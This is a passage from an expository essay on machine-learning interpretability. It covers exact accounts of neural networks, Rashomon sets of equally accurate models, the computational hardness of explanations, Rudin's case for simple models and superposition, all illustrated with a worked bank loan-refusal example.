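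Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied a weaker form of the idea to language models. The method turns the calculations of models with up to 70 billion parameters into linear formulas, with a relative error of about one in a million. Because these models don't use ReLU, it freezes every nonlinear factor at its value for the given text, which leaves a linear formula.

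A formula can give a neuron's exact output at one input but misstate how fast the output changes with the input. Some language models use neurons that compute x × s(x), where s is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, s is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding s fixed at 0.88 gives the formula 0.88 × x, which is exact at x = 2. But s also rises with x, so the output there grows at a rate of 1.09, not 0.88.

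Golden notes that each formula holds only for one text, not for similar ones, so it has to be computed again for every text. The formula is also large. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it includes a table of more than nine million numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). To get something readable, Golden extracts the few strongest patterns from the tables and translates them into words, which loses some of the information. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which the model continues with "most", the patterns include "bridge" and "most".

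### The network as a decision tree

People find small decision trees easy to follow, and *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to turn a neural network into a decision tree. Each neuron becomes a test of whether its input is above zero. The results determine which neurons are on, and each leaf, where a path through the tree ends, holds the linear formula for that pattern.

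For the loan network, the first question is whether new is above 0 and the second is whether debt + new is above 1. That makes four leaves. Nobody can answer no and then yes, since an existing customer's sum is at most 1, so we can delete that leaf. Three remain:

| New above 0? | Debt + new above 1? | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 + 0.05 × new |
| Yes | Yes | −0.25 + 0.30 × debt + 0.35 × new |

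Aytekin also gives a tree that does explain its network, which has four hidden neurons and learned to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. The tree had 16 leaves, of which 5 remained after he removed the contradictory ones. It shows that the network joined five straight lines together. Their boundaries are not symmetrical around zero, so the network did not learn the symmetry of squaring. Above 1, the network follows the line 3.47x − 2.83, which would give about 32 for the square of 10.

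In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) prove that every ordinary ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. They conclude that computing this tree lets people "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". That conclusion is fair for Aytekin's small network.

It is not true of the FICO network. Each neuron adds a level to the tree and can double the number of leaves, so 160 neurons allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ leaves, a number with 49 digits. Deleting the contradictory leaves helps, but the training data alone reach 7,423 of the rest. A single path through the tree is also hard to follow. Each step in an ordinary tree tests one feature, such as years in the major leagues, but each of the 160 steps here tests whether a weighted sum of all 35 features exceeds some number. Following one path takes about 5,600 multiplications, nearly as many as the network needs for the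 same prediction. Villani and McBurney themselves call it a challenge to find and store all the regions.

Jaakkola and Lee go in the opposite direction in *Locally Constant Networks*, using M neurons to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. They count this as an advantage of networks. Converting the network into a tree loses that compactness. Aytekin acknowledges that an exact tree needs infinitely many branches if the neurons use a smooth curve instead of ReLU.

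Newer methods keep the tree small enough for a computer to handle. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build only the branches that training cases reach. From tests on three small datasets, they project that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier exact method would need more than 10²³ gigabytes. However, they don't expect people to read the trees, which they describe as "possibly too complex to understand".

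In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) aim to produce trees that people can read. Their method leaves out connections that contribute too little to a neuron's output to be relevant. This shortens the paths, but the trees are no longer strictly equivalent to the network, although the title calls them equivalent.

### The prediction as a sum over training cases

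A prediction also has an exact history, because the training cases determined how the model's parameters changed during training. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) uses this history to write a prediction as a sum with one term for each training case.

The proof needs the idea of a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that records how much a prediction would change if that parameter rose slightly. In gradient descent, the usual training method, each training case i moves the parameters along its own gradient, ∇y(xᵢ). The size of the movement is −Lᵢ′, where Lᵢ′ measures how fast the error on that case grows as its prediction rises. When the parameters move, the prediction for a new case x changes as well. If the steps are extremely small, its rate of change is

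dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Lᵢ′ × ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Summing these changes over the whole of training gives the final prediction:

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ × ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

Here y₀(x) is the prediction before training. Domingos rewrites the sum as y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ). K, which he calls the path kernel, measures how similar two cases are by adding up the product of the two gradients over the course of training. A model of this form is a kernel machine, an older method that compares a new case with stored ones. Domingos argues that his result "greatly enhances the interpretability" of a network's weights, because it shows that they are a blend of the training examples.

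The loan network is simple enough to test this. Suppose the bank fixes the two neurons and trains only the three outer numbers, starting from zero, until the squared error stops falling. A borrower's gradient is then 1 followed by the outputs of the two neurons.

| Past borrowers | Gradient | Similarity to the refused borrower | Contribution to her 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
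| New, without high debt | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | −50 points |
| New, with high debt | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | +90 points |

The contributions follow from the final parameters, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. Only the last group can move the third parameter, so that group's total movement must be 0.30. The second parameter must end at 0.05, so the middle group's movement is −0.25, which leaves 0 for existing customers. Multiplying each movement by the similarity gives the last column.

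The sum is exact, but it would mislead almost anyone. New customers without high debt defaulted twice as often as existing customers, yet they appear to lower the refused borrower's risk by 50 points. This happens because every default by a new customer with high debt raised the predictions for all new customers, and the cases without high debt brought them back down. It is much simpler to say that 40 of the 100 past borrowers like her defaulted.

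The shares of individual borrowers are even less informative. After the prediction has settled at 40%, the 40 defaulters together still pull it up as much as the 60 people who repaid pull it down. Both totals keep growing as long as training continues. A single past borrower's contribution therefore depends on when the bank stopped training, although stopping later would not have changed any prediction.

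A further difficulty in larger networks is that the weights aᵢ and the constant b depend on the case x, as Domingos mentions in a remark after his proof. People can learn a regression's coefficients once and apply them to everyone, but here each new applicant has a new set of weights for all past borrowers. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence "difficult to interpret" and prefer the sum as it was before Domingos rewrote it.

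They also point out that real training takes steps of a definite size, and they derive a version for such steps that has a small error. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that with the step sizes people use in practice the error is significant, and removed it. Their formula adds up over training steps s as well as cases:

f(x) = b + Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢₛ K(x, xᵢ, s)

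Within each step, it holds the gradients of the training cases fixed, as the computer does, and averages the gradient of the new case along the line from the old parameters to the new ones. The weights then no longer depend on x, and neither does b if the untrained network gives the same output for every case. In general, the result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. It reduces to a single kernel machine if the gradient of the error stays constant during training, which Bell and colleagues show for the usual way of training classifiers.

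Their result resolves the complaint about changing weights, at least for classifiers. But using it requires the parameters from every step of training, and lenders may well have kept only the final set.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to the training methods that most developers use, such as Adam, which work on random batches of cases and adjust the step for each parameter. The extended formula describes the average output over the random batches, with an error of about the size of the learning rate, so it is not exact for any one trained network. Its assumptions also exclude the ReLU activation function.

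In all of these versions, two cases are similar if small changes to the parameters affect their predictions in the same way. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a wave, which can be any distance apart and still be similar in this sense. A person can compare the gradients in the loan network because each has only three entries. Each gradient has 6,401 entries in the FICO network and billions in a large language model. If the bank told the refused borrower that her gradient resembled that of borrower 612, she could not check the claim or see any reason for it.

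Courtois and colleagues found that the kernel helped them understand a network's predictions in simple problems with few inputs, but was much less informative when they trained a network to recover a shape from its outline. Domingos's theorem may still be a good starting point for finding influential training cases, but using it this way requires approximations and further choices.

### Why exactness is not enough

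In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A rigid cubic peg, slightly less than an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could deduce this from the positions and forces of all the atoms in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is too wide from corner to corner for the round hole. The same explanation would hold for a peg made of any other rigid material.

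The argument behind the example is that an explanation picks out what made a difference to the outcome and leaves out the rest, whereas an exact account of a calculation leaves out nothing. An exact account therefore does not, by itself, show a reader what made the difference.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, gives a procedure for getting from one to the other in his book *Depth* (2008). He starts with a complete account of the causes, then removes or loosens every detail he can while the rest still guarantees the outcome. In the loan network, the weight of 0.30 on the second neuron could be any number above 0.10 and the bank would still refuse the borrower. The remaining facts are that she is new, that she has high debt, that the network adds more than ten points for the combination, and that the bank's limit is 20%.

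Too much detail can also mislead. In Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981), a fox eats a rabbit. The exact paths of the two animals explain why this fox ate the rabbit at that spot. But if the rabbit had taken another path, another fox would probably have eaten it, so the large number of foxes better explains its death. Someone who knew only the paths might wrongly conclude that the rabbit would have survived by taking a different one.

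The exact formula contains all the information, but the refusal is explained by a comparison that somebody has to choose. For example, anyone who has the formula can set debt to 0, see the prediction fall to 10%, and conclude that the debt mattered. Two yes/no features allow only three possible changes, but with 35 features there are more than 34 billion sets that a person could change together, even before deciding how much to change each feature.

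A different objection to the first premise is that what counts as excess detail depends on the question. If the borrower asks why her risk is 40% and not 39%, the exact weight of 0.30 matters. An engineer looking for a fault may need a step that had no effect on this output. We can keep the premise if we apply it only to a particular question, but then nobody can shorten an account properly without knowing what the reader wants to find out.

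The argument therefore shows only that exactness is not enough to make an account explanatory. An exact account can still be easy to understand, as the four-row loan table is, but it becomes harder to follow as it grows. The EU's highest court has recognised this problem, ruling that a company cannot meet its duty to explain an automated decision merely by handing over a complex formula.

### What exact accounts are good for

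An exact record lets others repeat a calculation. If the bank keeps the parameters and the borrower's data, its reviewer can run the model again and confirm that it produced 40%, without understanding why.

Exact accounts can also prove things about a model. In the loan network, the coefficient for debt is not negative in any region, so more debt can never lower the predicted risk. Testing a sample of borrowers could not prove this. Sudjianto and colleagues checked their home-loan network in a similar way and found that a higher credit score went with a lower predicted risk, as lenders expect. But they checked only regions that contain training cases, and they note that new applicants may fall into others.

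Finally, exact accounts help researchers compute and test shorter explanations. Villani and McBurney use the local regression to calculate Shapley values. Each feature's share of the prediction is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and a comparison value. This calculation is fast and exact as long as the applicant, the comparison case and every mixture of the two are in the same region. If we ignore that condition and compare the refused borrower with somebody who has neither feature, the shares are 30 and 35 points, which add up to 65, but the two predictions differ by only 35.

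Monke and colleagues use their trees to check other methods. The tree and the network give the same outputs, so a method that depends only on a model's behaviour should rate the features the same way in both. The researchers also calculate each feature's importance directly from the network's weights and call the result the ground truth. Several popular methods gave different results, and the differences were larger in complex cases. Only the researchers' own method produced the right answer in cases where it was known in advance.

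That is good evidence against trusting the popular methods blindly. But "ground truth" is a strong term, and Monke and colleagues warn that "importance" can mean different things. The two loan networks give the same result for every borrower, yet the exact coefficient for debt is 0.30 in one and 0.60 in the other. A measure of importance based on such coefficients would be right about each network's weights, but the difference would be of no use to the refused borrower.

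## Why a short and faithful account is hard to find

The exact accounts of the FICO network were about as long as the network or much longer. A shorter account has to leave something out, and it is faithful only if it still agrees with the model on the cases it is meant to cover. Three problems make short, faithful accounts hard to find. First, when features interact, their separate effects do not add up to the prediction. Second, different models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. Third, even for a single model, finding the shortest true explanation of one prediction can take more computing power than anyone has.

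### Features that act together

An analyst can write any prediction function as a sum of a base number, a piece for each feature, a piece for each pair of features, and so on. This is a functional decomposition. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present software that estimates the pieces for a black box, and write the sum as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ fⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + …

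Each set of features, including the empty set, has its own piece, so d features give 2ᵈ pieces. The loan model has four. The FICO network, with 35 features, has 35 single-feature pieces, 595 pairs, 6,545 triples and more than 34 billion pieces in all. Many of them may be close to zero, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

In the loan table, the piece for the pair is the part of the refused borrower's risk that remains after we take away the separate effects. Starting from a borrower with neither feature (5%), debt alone adds nothing and being new alone adds 5 points. The rest is

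40 − 10 − 5 + 5 = 30 points

If the two features had only separate effects, this sum would be zero whatever those effects were. With a base of b₀ and effects of b₁ for debt and b₂ for being new, the sum is (b₀ + b₁ + b₂) − (b₀ + b₂) − (b₀ + b₁) + b₀ = 0. So no choice of one number for debt and one for being new can reproduce the bank's model.

Changing the scale sometimes removes an interaction, because effects that multiply on one scale add up on a logarithmic one. It doesn't help here, because high debt multiplies the odds of default by 6 for new customers but doesn't change them for existing customers.

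The size of each piece also depends on the starting point. Asashiba and colleagues choose the single-feature pieces that come closest to the model's predictions, and centre every piece so that it averages zero. For the refused borrower, this gives the average risk of 10%, plus 7.6 points for debt, 8.0 for being new and 14.4 for the pair, which also add up to 40%. The pair gets 14.4 points instead of 30 because the refused borrower is now compared with the average borrower. A person told only that debt adds 7.6 points cannot tell which comparison was used.

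Asashiba and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's predictions is lost if an analyst keeps only the base number and the single-feature pieces. For the bank's model, the loss is 41%. With only two features, the bank can fix this by mentioning the pair, but a model with hundreds of important pairs and triples can't be described as briefly.

### Models that fit equally well

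Suppose the bank's records have another column showing whether each borrower has savings. By coincidence, every past borrower with high debt had no savings, and everybody else had some. The bank trains two models. Both use whether the borrower is new, but model A also uses debt, while model B also uses savings. Both predict 5%, 5%, 10% and 40% for the four kinds of borrower, so they are equally accurate on all 1,000 rows.

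The refused borrower has high debt and no savings. A faithful explanation of model A names her debt, and a faithful explanation of model B names her lack of savings. If she wants a loan next year, the first suggests paying off the debt and the second suggests opening a savings account.

The models differ for applicants who don't fit the pattern. For a new customer with both high debt and high savings, model A predicts 40%, so the bank would refuse the loan, while model B predicts 10%, so the bank would grant it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that rival models in general can give similar predictions for one range of inputs and very different ones elsewhere. To choose between the two models, the bank needs records of borrowers who don't fit the pattern, since more records of the old kind would not help.

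Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The models that perform about equally well form a Rashomon set. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers adapt the definition to the purpose of their study. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, use a common version:

R = {h in H : M(h) ≥ M(h₀) − ε}

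Here H is the collection of models considered, M is a score such as accuracy, h₀ is the best model found, and ε is the loss of performance the analyst will tolerate. The set therefore depends on the choice of H and ε.

### How often rivals disagree

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The comparison covers only the roughly 68% of test cases for which all five models gave the same yes or no. For each case, Shapley values ranked each model's features by importance, and a rank correlation measured how closely two models' rankings agreed (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The two models differed on at least one of the top three features in 76.8% of comparisons, but had none of the three in common in only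 8.0%. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom a boosted ensemble and the logistic regression both rated as high-risk, the main feature was prior convictions in the ensemble and age in the regression.

Some of these models are not quite equally accurate. The logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average, and the ensembles 81.8% to 82.7%. Two models can also give the same yes-or-no answer but different estimates of the risk. The bank's regression and its complex model do this because the regression misses the interaction. Missed interactions also explain at least part of the disagreement between linear models and trees.

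A smaller comparison in the same study includes neural networks:

| Models compared | Share of comparisons with correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 6.7% |
| Two tree ensembles | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree ensemble | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 46.9% |
| Neural network and tree ensemble | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the kind of model drives disagreement between explanations, and supports this with an experiment in which boosted ensembles trained with different random seeds gave exactly the same explanations. This is weak evidence, because the software's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed most likely produced the same model. The neural networks are a better test, and a third of the comparisons between them showed disagreement, even though they were the same kind of model. *The Impact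 of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found that near-optimal networks that differed only in their random starting values often had markedly different attributions.

Woźnica and colleagues studied AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically and return the best one. On 28 datasets, they checked whether each program's near-optimal models shared at least one important feature. With a small tolerance, AutoGluon's models nearly always did, but H2O's did much less often. An H2O user could therefore more easily pick a model because its explanation suits them, which is called x-hacking.

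However, their measure is lenient, because it takes its best value, zero, whenever at least one feature is among the top k in every model. For the bank's models A and B and k = 2, it would be zero because being new is a top feature in both, although the other top feature is debt in one and savings in the other. A score of zero therefore still leaves room for manipulation, contrary to what Woźnica and colleagues say. Part of the gap between the programs may also exist because H2O used a different method to compute importance scores for its neural networks than for its other models.

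The problem affects science as well as lending. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity identify different genes as important, and examines how the range of settings an analyst tries determines which genes get reported.

An analyst can describe the whole set of near-optimal models instead of just one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019 to report the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any of these models. For debt in the extended loan table, the range would run from zero (model B) to its full importance in model A, so the bank's reviewer could see that the records do not settle how important debt is. For single cases, Thackshanaramana suggests using the average rank correlation among several models as a score. When four models agreed closely (a score above 0.7), a fifth agreed with them 89%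 of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. Neither method shows which model is right about the world, and models can agree because they share a mistake.

### Three questions about one refusal

Even after the bank has chosen one model, it may struggle to find a short explanation of a single decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines three questions that such an explanation might answer. Its example is a journal whose software rejects a paper, but the questions also apply to the refused loan.

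The minimum change is the smallest number of features that would have to differ to change the decision. An explanation that identifies such a change is called a counterfactual explanation, a type also used in legal debates about automated decisions. For the refused borrower the number is one, because she would have got the loan if either her debt had not been high or she had already been a customer. She can act only on her debt, but both changes count equally under the definition.

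A sufficient reason is a set of her feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. Her smallest one contains both high debt and being a new customer, because with only one of them she might have got the loan. An existing customer with high debt has a shorter one, because being an existing customer was enough for the bank to approve the loan whatever the debt.

To count completions, we fix some of the features and count how many combinations of the others lead to a refusal. If we fix only that the borrower is new, there are two combinations, and the bank refuses the one with high debt, so the count gives half. The real share of new customers refused is a quarter, because only 100 of the bank's 400 new customers had high debt and the count treats all combinations as equally likely.

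### How hard the questions are to answer

Trying every combination of two yes/no features is easy, but 100 such features have about 10³⁰ combinations, so an explanation is practical only if there is a shortcut. Complexity theory studies when such shortcuts exist. A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Computers can usually solve large cases of these problems.

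A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can instead quickly check a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly would need a large search to solve them. The #P-complete problems involve counting all solutions.

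Barceló and colleagues classified the questions for three kinds of model. Their results for trees also cover slightly more general diagrams whose branches can rejoin.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most k features that reverses the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
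| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, the minimum change is easy to find because every feature changes the score by a fixed amount. A computer ranks the features by how strongly they support the current decision and reverses the strongest first. In the loan regression, being new adds the most (13.4 points), and removing it lowers the refused borrower's score from 25.6% to 12.2%, so one change is enough to reverse the refusal. For a tree, the computer works upwards from the leaves and records, at each question, the fewest changes that lead to the opposite decision.

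A neural network can represent any logical formula, so it has no such order to exploit. The loan network's second neuron, max(0, debt + new − 1), gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical operation AND. The neuron max(0, 1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is NOT. An engineer can join such neurons into a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, and a method that quickly explained every network would also have to solve the puzzle.

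Linear models do no better than networks in the last row of the table. Counting the combinations that keep a score under the bank's limit is the same problem as counting the ways to fill a bag without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-complete. For trees, a computer can easily work out how many combinations each leaf covers and add them up.

Counting completions is easier for linear models than their tie with networks suggests. If the coefficients are whole numbers of modest size, as in a points-based scorecard, a computer can count the completions quickly by keeping a table of running totals. For other coefficients, it can quickly approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, neither shortcut exists for networks.

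Finding the minimum change is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a further assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights. This result agrees with the common view that deeper networks are harder to explain, though the proof needs a large difference in depth.

### Combining simple models

People often describe a single decision tree as readable and a forest as a black box. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that explanations are also harder to compute for an ensemble of trees than for a single tree. For a single tree, a computer can find the minimum change, the number of completions and the Shapley values (assuming independent features) in polynomial time. For an ensemble, finding the minimum change is NP-complete, counting completions is #P-complete, and calculating the Shapley values is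 at least as hard as counting completions.

Using fewer trees makes a short and faithful account easier to find, but using smaller trees does not. The results hold even if every tree is below a fixed size, so the difficulty comes from combining the votes. An ensemble's output depends only on which leaf a case reaches in each tree, so with k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations to examine. With ten leaves per tree, that is 1,000 combinations for three trees and 10⁴⁰⁰ for the 400 trees in the forests that James et al. used to identify cancers. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. But much of a forest's accuracy comes from having many trees, so using only a few reduces it.

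Linear models lose their advantage in even smaller ensembles. Finding the minimum change is NP-complete with just two. Bassan and colleagues' table shows that the result for the smallest sufficient reason needs five linear models, while counting is already hard with one. Their summary, that two linear models are too many for every kind of explanation, is less precise.

A model made of readable rules can also be hard to explain. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study decision sets, which are unordered lists of if-then rules with a default answer. Each rule is easy to read, but some kinds of explanation are harder to compute for a decision set than for a decision tree. To prove that a few feature values guarantee a decision, someone has to show that no combination of the other features' values would change it, and the rules can overlap in complicated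 ways.

The amount of computation needed also depends on whether the explanation covers one decision (local) or all of a model's decisions (global). A computer can quickly find the smallest set of features that settles one decision of a linear model, but Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the corresponding global task is coNP-complete. For decision trees, the global task is easy and the local one is hard. They also show that a single decision can have an enormous number of feature sets that each settle it but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. A bank that finds one of these sets has a true explanation, but perhaps not the only one or the most useful one.

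### What the hardness results assume

All of this assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems. Nearly all specialists believe it, but nobody has proved it. If it were false, every problem in the table of questions except the counting problems would be solvable in polynomial time.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is false. Under ETH, a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method takes fewer steps than this minimum, but still far more than polynomial time. 3-SAT is still NP-complete, and so are the problems in the table. The method also has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's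 claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every combination for any puzzle that could fit in a computer's memory.

The results on the depth of networks and the number of trees needed checking, because work of this kind sometimes relies on ETH. Barceló and colleagues and Bassan and colleagues instead use assumptions about the W-hierarchy, a ranking of problems, and Ordyniak and colleagues state their results in terms of the same ranking. One of these assumptions would follow from ETH, so researchers lost an argument for it when ETH turned out to be false. But, as Computational Complexity points out, a statement that follows from ETH can still be true.

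Hardness results also describe the worst case, and real models may be easier to explain. SAT solvers, programs for solving logic puzzles, often solve large practical problems quickly. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, design a language for specifying the kind of explanation a user wants. They prove that, for a decision tree, a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver is enough to answer any given yes/no question in the language. Researchers already use SAT solvers to explain tree-based models of moderate size.

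Barceló and colleagues study only yes/no features, though many of the later results extend to numerical ones. A more serious limit is that the questions cover all combinations of feature values, including combinations that never occur. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) consider adding a second model to filter out unrealistic cases. Their example is a tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, with a neural network that rejects pictures of anything else. For the tree alone, a computer can find in polynomial time a sufficient reason that contains no unnecessary pixels, but adding the network makes the task NP-hard because any explanation then depends on the network too.

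The filter can also make an explanation less faithful. Suppose the bank uses model A and, when explaining a refusal, considers only the kinds of borrower in its records. "New customer without savings" is then a sufficient reason for refusal, since all such people in the records had high debt. This reason is short and true of every realistic case, but it includes savings, which model A does not use.

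Finally, an explanation that is easy to compute may still be hard to understand. For a linear model with 10,000 features, a computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason and return a list of 3,000 features. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results show where computing an explanation is hard, which is only one obstacle to understanding a model.

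### Choosing a simpler model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that much of this difficulty is unnecessary, since a bank can avoid it by using a simple model when one is just as accurate. She thinks one usually is for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Her team gained far more by correcting mistakes in the data that they noticed when reading the models.

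Rudin's best-known example is again COMPAS. A program called CORELS used the same kind of data to produce three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. If people enter 1% of those factors incorrectly, more than half of all forms contain an error. She adds that nobody could make much money selling the three rules, which helps explain why courts buy the complicated product.

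She also argues that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, since an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. This is a good argument against explaining a whole model with a second, simpler one, but it does not apply to every partial account. For example, "The bank's model approves all existing customers" is short and always true, but it could not replace the model because it doesn't cover new customers.

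Rival models strengthen her case in one way. If many models fit the data about equally well, it is more likely that one of them is simple, and the bank loses little by choosing it. But the other models still fit. In the extended loan table, a three-line rule that uses debt would fit as well as one that uses savings. The bank could read either rule and see which feature it uses, but it still wouldn't know which feature matters in the world.

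Rudin describes a case where people confused two models in this way. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. She replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the linear model could match many of the scores by using race even though COMPAS does not.

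### Additive models, and where simplicity costs accuracy

A generalized additive model is more flexible than a regression but still has a short description. It keeps the base number and the single-feature pieces of the functional decomposition and drops the rest:

g(prediction) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The function g sets the scale, for example log-odds. In a regression each piece is a straight line, but here it can be any curve that the data support. The model can capture a relation that rises and then falls, such as hotel bookings as temperature increases. The analyst can draw each curve, and an applicant can find her own value on each one, read off the amount it contributes, and add up the amounts. The curves are the model itself, so explaining it doesn't require a second model that might give different results.

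For the loan table, an additive model does no better than the regression, because a yes/no feature has only two values and a straight line fits any two points. The model needs a piece for the pair of features, which explainable boosting machines can add. They use the fact, explained by Asashiba and colleagues, that an ensemble of trees with at most h levels of questions contains no interactions among more than h features. Trees with one question each therefore add up to a set of curves, and trees with two levels can also capture interactions between two features. The analyst can draw each pair as a coloured grid. A handful of grids is readable, but 35 features have 595 possible pairs, too many for anyone to study.

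Different additive models can still fit the same data equally well. In the extended loan table, the effect could be split between the debt and savings curves in any proportion without changing any prediction for past borrowers.

How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the data. In Thackshanaramana's results, plain logistic regression was on average 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points behind the tree ensembles. All the models used default settings, and nobody prepared the features by hand, whereas Rudin's claim is about data that an analyst has worked on. In the credit study by Medina-Olivares and colleagues, logistic regression came close to a partly neural model on most datasets but fell far behind on one. An additive model can recover the part of such a gap that comes from curved relations, but not the part that comes from interactions it leaves out, so the lender has to fit one to find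 out how much of the gap it closes.

For tables like the bank's, then, Rudin is right that a lender should try a simple model first and justify anything more complex. Her objection is weaker for images and text. A feature of an image is the brightness of one pixel, and a curve for that pixel would be almost useless, because the same face or tumour can appear anywhere in the picture. The meaning of a word likewise depends on the words around it. Nearly all the useful information is in interactions among many features, which additive models exclude by design. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes building some interpretability into the networks. That may make parts of a network easier to follow, but it doesn't turn the network into a simple model.

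## When a network's internal variables match no familiar concept

Every number in the bank's regression belongs to a named column. The loan network's second neuron is also easy to name, because it is on only for new customers with high debt. Suppose the bank also asks applicants for a letter, which a neural network processes. One applicant writes that she needs the money "to bridge the gap until my new job starts". A list of important words might show that "bridge" and "gap" counted against her, but not whether the network treated them as a sign of unemployment, a brief shortage of cash, or something loan officers have no word for.

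A network computes internal variables between its input and output that nobody has named, so knowing which inputs matter leaves a step unexplained. When a network classifies a photograph, for example, the most important pixels may outline a cat's ear, but the outline doesn't show whether the network detects ears, triangles or fur. A regression has no such intermediate step because it computes its output directly from its input variables.

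### From neurons to circuits

The simplest way to look for meaning inside a network is to take one neuron, collect the inputs that give it its highest values, and see what they have in common. Often they seem to share nothing. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is that a network needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two internal variables but has to record three concepts. It could use these patterns:

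cats = (1, 0), cars = (−0.5, 0.87), contracts = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can test for a concept with a ReLU neuron whose weights are the concept's pattern. For a text about cats, the cat neuron outputs 1 and the neurons for the other two concepts output 0. For a text about cats and cars, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and car neurons each output about 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement, called superposition, therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the variables hard to interpret one at a time, because the first is nonzero for all three concepts.

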